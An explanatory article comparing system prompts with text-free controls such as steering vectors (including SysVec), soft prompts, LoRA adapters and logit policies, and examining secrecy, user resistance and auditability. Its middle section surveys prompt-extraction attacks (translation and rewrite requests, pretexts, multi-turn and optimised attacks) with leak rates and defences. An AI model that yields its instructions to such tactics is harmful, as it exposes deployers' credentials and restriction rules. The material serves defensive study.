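# Controlling a language model from outside its context window: secrecy, resistance to users, and accountability

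## What is in the context window, and what can act on a model from outside it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a product configured for a purpose, such as a support assistant, a tutor, or a character in a game. The deployer is the company or person who configures the model and offers it to users, and may also be the developer who trained it.

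Most deployers adapt a general-purpose model to a product by writing instructions in ordinary language, which the model reads before anything the user types. Researchers have since developed ways to change a model's behaviour without instructions, by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The choice between these methods affects how well a deployer can keep its settings secret, how easily users can undo them, and who can check what the deployer has done.

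### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

Language models work on tokens. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as a basic unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Every token comes from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to teaching material from the University of New Mexico, so a 300-word set of instructions takes up about 400 tokens.

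The context window is all the text, as tokens, that a model reads when it produces its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation, counts the reply as part of the window, because each token the model produces becomes part of the text it reads to produce the next one. The window also holds earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of any tools the model may call, and the results those tools return. The largest windows on Anthropic's models hold a million tokens. Products often add documents from a search and stored notes about the user, so someone who types a single line may have supplied only a small share of what the model reads.

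The system prompt is instruction text that a deployer places in the context before the user's messages. It typically sets a tone, a role and a range of permitted topics. Pape and colleagues write the full input as a pair, x = (s, u), where s is the system prompt and u is the user's text. The model receives the pair as one continuous sequence, with special tokens marking where the system part ends and the user part begins. In the sample that Pape and colleagues reproduce for Meta's Llama 3.1, a system prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate turns an answer about *Star Wars* into pirate speech.

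The sequence itself doesn't give the system part authority over the user part, so developers have to train the model to prioritize it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's version, the Chain of Command, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025) proposes moving system prompts out of the context altogether. It attributes much of their weakness to the deployer's text and the user's text entering through the same channel, which gives a user room to manipulate or override what the deployer wrote.

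Suppose Alder Kitchen, an online kitchen appliance shop, puts an assistant on its website and does not want it to name competitors. The shop writes a system prompt: "You are the shopping assistant of Alder Kitchen. Help customers choose among our products. Never name another retailer." A customer who asks where a certain kettle is cheaper gets an answer about the shop's own offers. The customer does not see the system prompt that led to this answer, but it is in the context window, a few lines above the question.

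### How a context becomes a next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding, and its length d is typically several thousand.

Each layer then updates the vector at every position. One part of the layer, attention, copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Another part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. A model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token.

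After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next one.

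The shop's system prompt works entirely in this way. Its tokens produce activations, attention carries information from them to later positions, and by the last layer the tokens that would begin a rival's name have low scores. A prompt is one way among others of changing activations. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits Heyman and Vandeputte with making this argument explicitly. They treat prompting as a form of activation steering and train interventions that approximate a prompt's effects.

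System prompts can be thousands of tokens long, and *You Can’t Steal Nothing* notes that the model has to process them again with each query. The paper also reports that instructions at the start of a long context tend to have less effect as the conversation grows.

### The steering formula

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. In its basic form it replaces the activation h with

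h' = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and v is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length as h. The steering coefficient α is a single number that sets the strength. The next layer receives h' in place of h and carries on as usual. With vectors of only three numbers, if h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0, 1, −0.5) and α is 2, then h' is (0.2, 1.0, −0.5). The weights, which are the numbers the model acquired in training, stay as they were.

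A positive α pushes the model towards whatever v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train interventions to work in both directions, on concepts such as "terms related to apple trees" and on rules such as including a telephone number in the response. Values of α from different papers are hard to compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) first scales v to length one, so α alone sets the size of the push, while *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) leaves v at its original length.

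Engineers usually obtain v by running the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and examples of its opposite, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two best-known methods. Activation Addition takes the difference from a single pair of examples and adds it at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Engineers can also train a more elaborate vector, called a system vector, to reproduce the effect of a particular system prompt.

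Alder Kitchen could use the averaging recipe. Its engineers write a few hundred customer questions and give each one two answers, one that names a rival shop and one that mentions only Alder's own stock. They run the model on each question with each answer, subtract the activations for the first answer from those for the second, and average the differences. They add the resulting vector at one middle layer whenever the assistant generates text, and delete the system prompt. When a customer asks where the kettle is cheaper, the context window contains the customer's question and nothing from the shop.

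To add a vector, the shop needs access to the model's inner computation, which it has if it runs an openly released model on its own servers. A shop that rents a model through an interface that accepts only text can write a system prompt, but it cannot add a vector unless the developer offers that as a service.

### Two senses of "hidden"

People call both versions of the shop's rule hidden, but in different senses. Deployers usually hide a system prompt from the user, partly to protect proprietary material, as Pape and colleagues note. The whole prompt is still in the model's context window, so the model can in principle repeat it. The customer cannot see the shop's vector either, but in this case no text in the context window states the rule. The vector only changes the model's activations.

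Even the deployer's staff can interpret a vector only to a limited extent, because it is just a few thousand decimal numbers. They know what it is for because they know which examples were used to make it. A shop that downloads a ready-made vector relies instead on the uploader's description of what it does. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, already hosts a large number of these vectors.

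### Other controls that leave no text

Steering vectors are one of several controls that put no readable instruction into the context. Fine-tuning, the oldest of them, trains an existing model further on chosen examples and so changes its weights. Developers also use training to shape a model's general character, sometimes from a written document. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as playing a crucial role in training and directly shaping the models' behaviour. A model can still reveal such a text when it is not in the context. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and how Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the document in training. The version Anthropic later released runs to over 35,000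 tokens, more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt.

A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper relative of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W' = W + αAB

A and B are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Wu and colleagues use adapters of rank 4. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, such an adapter holds 32,768 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A steering vector for a model of that width holds 4,096 numbers. The deployer can merge the adapter into W, after which it adds no computation, or keep it separate, which adds some computation but allows the deployer to swap it for another. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* argues that this family of methods is unrealistic at scale, because it would require storing a modified model for each of the more than three million customised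 versions of ChatGPT that users made within two months.

Soft prompts act at the start of the computation. The deployer skips the token table and feeds the model a sequence of vectors found by optimisation. These take up positions in the input as a written prompt does, so they are outside the context window only in the sense that they are not text. Pape and colleagues optimise such vectors until the model answers sample questions as it would under the original system prompt. The vectors match no entry in the table, so they can't be accurately translated back into tokens. *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, also guards against leaks by replacing the original prompt with a proxy.

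A logit policy, at the other end of the computation, is a rule that changes the scores of candidate next tokens just before the software picks one. Alder Kitchen could write a rule that lowers the score of any token that would complete a competitor's name. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, observes that the technique is already mature enough for production, since systems that watermark generated text work by shifting token scores according to a secret pattern. A policy can also make whole ways of framing a subject more or less likely without ruling out any word.

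The table compares these controls by who can read them. Here, an outside auditor can send inputs and see outputs but has no access to the deployer's servers or files.

| Control | User | Model | Deployer's staff | Outside auditor | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually no | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | Only through disclosure or a leak | Editing the text |
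| Steering vector | No | Not as text | As numbers, plus any record of the examples behind them | No | A new coefficient, or a new vector from new examples |
| Fine-tuning | No | Not as text in the context | Training data, if they hold it; the weights only as numbers | No | Another training run |
| LoRA adapter | No | Not as text in the context | Training data, if they hold it; the adapter only as numbers | No | A smaller training run, or a swap for another adapter |
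| Soft prompt | No | As input vectors that match no tokens | As numbers, plus the original prompt if they kept it | No | A new optimisation run |
| Logit policy | No | No, it acts after the scores are computed | Yes, if it is a written rule; less so if a trained classifier supplies the scores | No | Editing the rule or its strength |

The last column shows part of why steering appeals to deployers. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that steering requires no retraining and far less computation than fine-tuning. Alder Kitchen could double the strength of its rule by changing one number, and the change would not appear in the context window.

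### What advocates claim, and the objection

Advocates claim three benefits for taking a rule like the shop's out of the text. The first is secrecy. *You Can't Steal Nothing* holds that users cannot make a model repeat a system prompt that is not in its context. The second is resistance to users. According to Wu and colleagues, users' messages can defeat a written instruction but have much less effect on a steered model. The third is that a model does not talk about its instructions in its answers if they are not in its context.

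The objection is about accountability. Camargo argues that people cannot tell from a deployed system's outputs alone which part of it causes a behaviour, so if they cannot read the control, they cannot establish what the deployer has done.

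## How system prompts are extracted, and how often it succeeds

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance. An attacker can do this without access to the deployer's servers, by sending messages and reading the replies as any customer would. How much secrecy a deployer gains by removing the prompt from the context window depends on how often these attacks work and how much effort a successful one takes.

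### Why a model can repeat its prompt

A useful model has to be able to reproduce text from its context. When a customer pastes a warranty into Alder Kitchen's assistant and asks for a summary, a translation or the exact wording of a clause, attention carries material from earlier positions into the answer. It can do the same with the shop's system prompt, because the prompt and the warranty are tokens in one sequence. A developer who removed this ability would have a model that couldn't quote a document. The developer can instead train the model to refuse messages that look like attempts to get at the instructions, but this protects the prompt only when the model recognises the attempt.

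Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that training a model to rank the deployer's text above the user's can also fail against attacks its designers did not anticipate.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined what happens inside a model when a written prohibition fails. They ran three small open models on 200,000 combinations each of system prompt, prohibition and attack, and computed

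DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the answer's tokens give to the prohibition, and A_adv is the average they give to the attacker's message. When an attack succeeded, the ratio tended to be lower, and the difference was already there at the first token of the answer.

The two groups of tokens started with similar activations but diverged when the model computed raw attention scores, which measure how well each earlier token matches what the model is about to write. An attacker's request matches an answer to that request better than a general prohibition does. The model then converts the scores into attention weights with the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities, so a token whose raw score is 1 higher gets about 2.7 times the attention. Yang and colleagues call the result attention drift. Their measurements show that drift and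 leakage are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

### Four kinds of attack

The simplest attack is to ask for the system prompt, and this works on some products. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming agent, for its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens of instructions.

If a model refuses to reveal its system prompt, the attacker can ask for a task that uses it, such as translating it, reformatting it or filling in a form from it. The attacker can also claim to need the prompt for an audit or a piece of fiction. Another method is to spread the request over several turns, starting with something harmless, so that no single message looks suspicious.

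Attackers find optimised strings by computer search. They set up their own models with known system prompts, adjust a query until it reliably extracts those prompts, and then send the same query to the real target. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes PLeak, an attack from 2024, as working this way. A later attack, LeakAgent, uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker.

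An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt from ordinary answers, without ever asking for it. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) describes a method called output2prompt, which does this using replies to everyday questions about what an assistant does. If Alder Kitchen's assistant steers every question about prices back to its own stock, a patient customer can work out the rule. Refusal training helps little, because genuine customers ask the same questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model, which also means doing without its effects.

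### Leakage rates in 2026

The broadest evidence on deployed products comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They took attack queries from public security collections and sent each one ten times. In total, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%.

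The researchers did not have the true prompts, so they asked developers to confirm suspected leaks where they could contact them. Otherwise, they required the suspected prompt to appear with consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten repeats, and two researchers then had to agree independently. A model could still invent the same plausible instructions seven times, so some of the unconfirmed cases may be false. But the overall extraction rate fits earlier work. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were open to extraction.

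Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem of recognition by planting their own secret. Their audit, Nevan, covered 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, including translation, poetry and games. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to extract the code. Only a reply containing the exact code counted as a capture.

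The agent extracted the code from 296 models, or 82%. Excluding 17 models that couldn't be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, the share was 86%. Requests for a French translation extracted the code from 116 models, even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation. Requests for a rewrite in simpler English extracted it from another 67. The agent tried French first and stopped testing each model after one success, so these counts can't be used to rank the techniques or to estimate how often a given attack works on a given model.

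Newer models did much better. The 50 that kept the code include Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed it. The pattern has exceptions, since GPT-5 kept the code but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. After the easy captures, about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more. Serpa and colleagues caution that a model without a capture has withstood only the attacks they tried. The test is also easy in one respect, because the model has a random code to protect and an explicit ban on revealing it. A model that protects the code might still describe the substance of a 300-word system prompt to anyone who asks politely.

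*Just Ask* has the most striking headline, a 100% success rate on 41 commercial models, and the loosest definition of success. Zheng and colleagues gave a programming agent 14 single-message techniques and 14 multi-turn patterns, with 20 attempts per model. The agent chose among techniques by a standard formula for balancing what has worked against what remains untried:

score = r + √2 · √(ln N / n)

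Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts across all techniques. A rarely used technique gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the agent uses it more. Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns for models available only through a company's interface and 1.3 for community-modified models.

An extraction counted as successful if its consistency score reached 0.7. This score averages the similarity of a model's answers when the agent repeats one technique and their similarity across different techniques. To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues compared extracted prompts with reference texts where they could. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the text published by its developer, xAI, and one extracted Claude Code prompt scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered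 from the installed software. In tests with known prompts on four models, consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

For most of the 41 models, there was nothing to check the extraction against. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 68% consisted of a basic identity and generic principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model reached through OpenRouter may have no hidden prompt, in which case a consistent description of its principles would come from training. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, so a model's description of itself can be consistent but false. The checked cases are good evidence that extraction works on leading products, but the 100% figure mostly measures how consistently models describe themselves.

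### What deployers fear losing

Many deployers try to keep their prompts private. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had prompts that included an instruction not to disclose them, and some called the text confidential. The share of developers who wanted secrecy was probably higher, since others may have relied on the platform to provide it.

One fear is that someone will use an extracted prompt to copy a product. Jiang and colleagues point out that if a company builds on a model anyone can rent, its prompt may be a larger competitive advantage than the model. Yang and colleagues found the application's task and operating rules in every prompt they recovered, and they think this is enough to clone the application's function. However, they did not build any clones, and they acknowledge that their scores do not measure how useful a leaked prompt is to whoever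 gets it.

A prompt can also show an attacker the exceptions to the model's restrictions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that permits detailed answers once the user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who reads that rule knows which purpose to claim. In the six-platform study, 0.8% of the leaking applications revealed internal rules for resisting manipulation, including the conditions under which the model refuses.

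Credentials embedded in a prompt do the most immediate damage when it leaks. The same study found them in 1.6% of the leaking applications, roughly 17. The developer of a popular travel planner had written the key to a paid mapping service into the prompt, where anyone who extracted it could run up charges. Another 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as telephone numbers and home addresses, and 4.7% contained material from private documents. A leak can also embarrass a deployer by showing customers what it told the model to do, so extraction is also one way for outsiders to investigate a system.

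### Defences that leave the text in place

The easiest defence is a warning in the prompt itself. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions on four leading models of early 2026, using prompts they had written and measuring how similar the extracted text was to the original. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long warning that described the known attack techniques and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.587, but all four models still revealed much of the prompt's substance.

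Deployers can also try to isolate the user's text by placing protective instructions before and after it, which is called the sandwich defence. Nayan and colleagues ran two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, against four small open models and measured how often each recovered the complete prompt. The success rate was between 74% and 98% without a defence, depending on the model and the attack, and between 37% and 95% with the sandwich defence. A filter that suppresses replies overlapping with the prompt reduced the success rate to between 9% and 33%.

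PromptKeeper checks each reply after the model has written it and before the user sees it. It computes the average log-probability of the reply's tokens,

M = (1/n) Σ log P(r_i | p, q, r_1 … r_{i−1})

where p is the system prompt, q the user's query and r_1 to r_n the tokens of the reply. In advance, Jiang and colleagues estimate how M is distributed for replies written with the prompt and for replies written without it. The ratio of the two densities at the observed M shows which group the reply resembles. If it looks too much like the group that depends on the prompt, the system treats it as a leak. The deployer sets the tolerance, and the default aims to let through no more than 5% of leaking replies.

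A plain refusal at this point would reveal information about the prompt. Suppose a customer guesses that Alder Kitchen's prompt contains a sentence forbidding the assistant to name other retailers, and gets the assistant to repeat that sentence. If the system blocks the reply only when it matches the real prompt, the block confirms the guess, and the customer can reconstruct the prompt one guess at a time. PromptKeeper therefore discards the reply and generates another with a dummy prompt of similar length and form but generic content, so the customer gets a normal-looking answer whether or not the original reply was discarded.

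Two 2026 tests of the defence PromptKeeper disagree. Nayan and colleagues found that attackers recovered the complete prompt in at most 3% of cases, but this measure makes the defence look better because it doesn't count a paraphrase that gives away every rule. Yang and colleagues had a language model score leaks from 1 to 10. PromptKeeper scored 5.85 on Llama 3.1, no better than some simple changes to the prompt's wording. It also reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions on all three models they tested. They attribute this to the variety of normal replies in real applications, which makes ordinary answers hard to distinguish from leaks by probability alone.

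| Defence | Leak score, 1–10, in Yang and colleagues (lower is better) | Answer quality, 1–10, same tests (higher is better) | Complete prompt recovered, in Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | not listed | 74–98% |
| Warning in the prompt | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 | not tested |
| Instructions around the user's text | not tested | not tested | 37–95% |
| Filter on replies | not tested | not tested | 9–33% |
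| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 | 0–3% |
| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 | not tested |
| AdvGuard | not tested | not tested | 1–9% |

Yang and colleagues based their defence, AREA, on their account of attention drift. It keeps the system prompt and the warning as text, and adds a short soft prompt after the warning. Training adjusts this soft prompt to raise attention to the warning, produce a fixed refusal to attacks, and leave answers to ordinary queries unchanged. Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end processor. Because it rewards the refusal directly, the good results don't prove that attention caused the leaks. The defence weakened when the researchers simulated an attacker who picked the best query in each round by comparing replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity between replies and prompt had risen to about 0.67. A real attacker can't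 make that comparison, so the result is an upper bound for this kind of search.

AdvGuard, from Nayan and colleagues, looks for extraction across a whole conversation. It links each message to the most similar earlier one and passes unusually large clusters to a trained classifier, which can block the session. A detector that checked messages one at a time found only 69% of the attack messages mixed into long conversations, while the full system found all of them. AdvGuard analyzes a cluster only once the cluster holds 30 messages, and its design does not cover an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts. At the highest false-alarm rate in the tests, about 3.4%, a shop that receives 10,000 genuine messages a day would block about 340 of them.

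Leaks can also be detected before the answer starts. Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model's activations after it reads a message predict whether it is about to leak its system prompt. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same signal in word probabilities, which are easier to obtain than activations. Its method, LeakGauge, appends a short sentence announcing disclosure to the end of the input and records the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. The sentence is more likely to follow an attack than a harmless question, and a very small neural network turns the probabilities into a risk score. The deployer then removes the sentence, and the model answers as usual. On Llama 3.1, the check added about 10 milliseconds.

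Zhang and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless query. Across eleven open models, AUROC ranged from 0.944 to 0.991 on system prompts and attacks that were both absent from training. When they left out the added sentence and used the probabilities of the message's own last words, AUROC for the smaller Llama 3.1 model on unseen attacks was 0.611, not far above chance. However, the harmless queries in the system-prompt tests were factual questions from a public collection. False alarms are most likely on harmless messages that are much more like attacks, such as a customer's honest request to translate the text above.

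### The argument that the prompt need not be secret

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes system prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language model applications in 2025. Serpa and colleagues quote its advice that the prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. Keys, passwords and database connection details should never be in it. Serpa and colleagues add that deployers should use controls outside the model to enforce any behaviour that matters, by checking the model's output and applying fixed rules before consequential actions. If Alder Kitchen's assistant can issue refunds, ordinary code should enforce the refund limit, because a customer might talk the model out of a limit written in the prompt even without having read the prompt.

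Companies disagree on how serious a leak is. All six platforms acknowledged the reports that Yang and colleagues sent them, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a severity rating, which was medium. Some developers publish their own system prompts, including xAI, which put Grok's on GitHub in 2025, and Anthropic, which does so for its Claude models. Zheng and colleagues observe that Grok also describes its instructions freely when asked, and they interpret this as a design choice.

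On this view, the secrecy steering offers is worth much less than the leakage rates suggest. A deployer who follows OWASP's advice has already moved credentials and critical checks out of the prompt, so an attacker can take mostly wording. Alder Kitchen would lose little if a rival read its three sentences. Secrecy still matters to a company whose product is largely a long, carefully tested prompt, and to one that does not want its customers to know what the prompt contains. Such a company also has to consider the loss in answer quality, because the methods that replace the text with vectors leaked least in the tests by Yang and colleagues but produced clearly worse answers than a prompt with a warning.

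## How a system prompt is turned into a vector

A deployer who removes the system prompt from the context window still wants the model to behave as though the prompt were there. Steering vectors made by averaging activation differences work best for a single trait, but a system prompt usually combines a role, a tone and several instructions. *You Can't Steal Nothing*, presented at a computer security conference in 2025, points out that these vectors work poorly for complex, precise requirements. In it, Bochuan Cao and five colleagues instead train one vector to imitate a whole system prompt, a method they call SysVec.

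### Training the vector

The deployer first collects questions like those users will ask. The model answers each question x once with the system prompt in its context, which gives the preferred answer y_w, and once without it, which gives the non-preferred answer y_l. Nobody has to write or rate any answers. For Alder Kitchen's question about a cheaper kettle, y_w describes the shop's own offers, while y_l may list several rivals.

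Training then looks for the vector v that minimises

L(v) = −E[ log σ( β log (P_v(y_w | x) / P(y_w | x)) − β log (P_v(y_l | x) / P(y_l | x)) ) ]

P(y | x) is the probability that the unmodified model answers question x with the text y, calculated as the product of the probabilities of y's tokens. P_v(y | x) is the same probability when the software adds v to the activations at one layer. The system prompt is absent from both. The fraction with y_w therefore measures how much the vector raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the fraction with y_l measures the same for the non-preferred answer. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly a given difference counts, and E is the average over the training questions.

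A vector of zeros changes nothing, so both fractions are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the vector makes the preferred answer 20 times as probable and the other answer half as probable, the logarithms are 3.00 and −0.69, a difference of 3.69. With β at 0.1, σ(0.369) is 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.53. Training adjusts the numbers in v to lower the loss further. Cao and colleagues adapted this objective from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a whole model on pairs of better and worse answers.

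The system prompt influences the vector only through the answers, because its text does not appear in the formula. A clause that never affects an answer in training therefore cannot affect the vector. If Alder Kitchen's prompt includes an instruction about recalled products but no training question involves a recall, the vector will not contain that instruction.

Once training is finished, the software adds αv to the activations at the chosen layer whenever the model runs. The experiments used layer 15 and α = 1 for the two Llama models, and layer 13 and α = 2.5 for Mistral. Small changes to these settings made little difference on Llama-3-8B, but a badly chosen layer lowered quality considerably. Good settings for one system prompt also tended to work for others. The effect did not increase in a clearly linear way with α, as it does for vectors made by averaging, so a deployer can't count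 on doubling α to double the effect.

### How well the vector replaces the text

The experiments used the leaked system prompts of five custom versions of ChatGPT. One ran games of Dungeons & Dragons, one played a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, one taught machine learning in childlike metaphors, one gave advice on academic papers, and one spoke as a Stoic philosopher. For each version, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Cao and colleagues trained vectors for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

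GPT-4o also scored the answers, with 1 as the lowest possible score. It read the original system prompt, the question and the answer, then judged whether the answer followed the prompt and addressed the question accurately. The table gives the average scores on Llama-3-8B, including those for two alternatives that also leave no text in the context. Cao and colleagues trained each alternative twice, once for as long as SysVec and once until it stopped improving.

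| Control on Llama-3-8B | Quality score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| System prompt as text | 7.35 |
| SysVec | 7.32 |
| Soft prompt, trained until it stopped improving | 6.41 |
| Soft prompt, same training time as SysVec | 6.05 |
| LoRA adapter, trained until it stopped improving | 5.84 |
| LoRA adapter, same training time as SysVec | 4.47 |
| No system prompt | 3.49 |

The vector closed 99% of the gap between having no prompt and having the written one, and results on the other two models were similarly close. SysVec's lead over LoRA and soft prompts is harder to interpret, because those two were trained on a standard objective that only raises the probability of the preferred answers. SysVec's objective also lowers the probability of the other answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from using a vector and how much from the objective.

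All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind current products. Using a language model as the judge is common but adds uncertainty, especially as the same model wrote the questions. A single overall score can also hide failures, since an answer in the right voice that breaks one minor rule may lose only a point. Cao and colleagues trained vectors for 20 further prompts, but for those they measured only leakage, which was lower than with other defences.

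Because the training and test questions came from the same generator, the vector might have fitted patterns specific to that generator. To check, Cao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku write another 200 questions. On these, the vector scored below the written prompt by 0.23 on Llama-2, 0.08 on Llama-3 and 0.37 on Mistral. These gaps are small, but both sets of questions came from language models given the same instructions. Real customers misspell words, change the subject and paste in screenshots of text, so a deployer would do better to train on real messages.

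The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Accuracy with SysVec was within 1% of accuracy with the written prompt, whereas a LoRA adapter lost about 5%. All three models did slightly better with no system prompt, so a role can lower accuracy on unrelated questions however the deployer imposes it.

### What training and editing cost

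Training a vector for Llama-3-8B took about 27 minutes on average on one H100, a high-end processor for AI work. In return, later queries become cheaper, since the model no longer has to process the prompt's tokens. The number of queries after which training has paid for itself is

N = T_train / (t_text − t_vector)

where T_train is the training time and the other two terms are the average times per query with the text and with the vector. The Stoic application had the longest prompt, at 996 tokens. Its training took 1,705 seconds, and the time per query fell from 5.17 to 2.78 seconds, so N is about 716. Across the five applications, N ranged from 716 to 3,207 for full answers. When the model produced only one token per query, it ranged from about 18,700 to 43,600.

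The figures for full answers may overstate the benefit of removing the prompt. With one token of output, removing the Stoic prompt saved only 0.09 seconds, so nearly all of the 2.4 seconds saved on a full answer came from generating the rest of the answer. Cao and colleagues argue that a written prompt slows generation even if the deployer stores its processed form between queries, because the model must still attend to the prompt for each new token. By a rough calculation, however, attention to 996 extra tokens adds only about 3% to the arithmetic Llama-3-8B does per token. Some of the saving may have come from shorter answers, but the paper does not report answer lengths with the timings.

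The clearest advantage of a text prompt is that it is easier to edit. Alder Kitchen can add a sentence to a written prompt in seconds, and the change applies to the next customer. With SysVec, the shop has to generate new answers and train again. Cao and colleagues shortened this process by starting from the existing vector and treating answers written with the new prompt as preferred and those written with the old prompt as non-preferred. They tested this by deleting about 20% of the Stoic prompt, training a vector on the rest, and then retraining with the full prompt. The retraining took 914 seconds on average over ten attempts, about 46% less than starting from scratch.

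A quarter of an hour is acceptable for a planned change, but too long when a product has just been recalled and the assistant is still recommending it. The test also covered only restoring missing sentences, so it doesn't show how completely retraining removes a rule already in the vector. Checking an edited vector is harder than reading an edited text, because the deployer has to run the model on many questions and look at the answers. The vector also works only with the model it was trained on, so the deployer has to train every vector again after an upgrade, while a written prompt usually needs few changes.

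Cao and colleagues suggest adding a written instruction on top of the vector in emergencies. When they tested this with a request to answer in French, the model complied in 91.0% of cases with the vector in place and 92.5% when the whole prompt was text. Deployers who only rent a model depend on its owner for every edit. Cao and colleagues propose a service in which these deployers submit a written prompt and the owner trains and runs the vector for them.

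### Prompting and steering on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, covers hundreds of behaviours, although each is much simpler than a system prompt. A typical task is to work references to the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about something else. A language model gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

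H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low score on any one of the three lowers H more than it lowers the ordinary average. An answer that scores 2 each for concept and instruction but 0.5 for fluency gets an H of 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5.

Wu and colleagues compared prompts with trained vectors on four models in 2025. On the largest, Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.547 and the best trained vector scored 1.269. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the vectors in two ways. Its training method learns the coefficient α together with the vector, so nobody has to tune α for each concept afterwards. It also adds the vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the user's message, not to the tokens the model generates.

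| Model | Prompt | Best vector, Wu and colleagues | Best vector, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | not tested | 1.102 |

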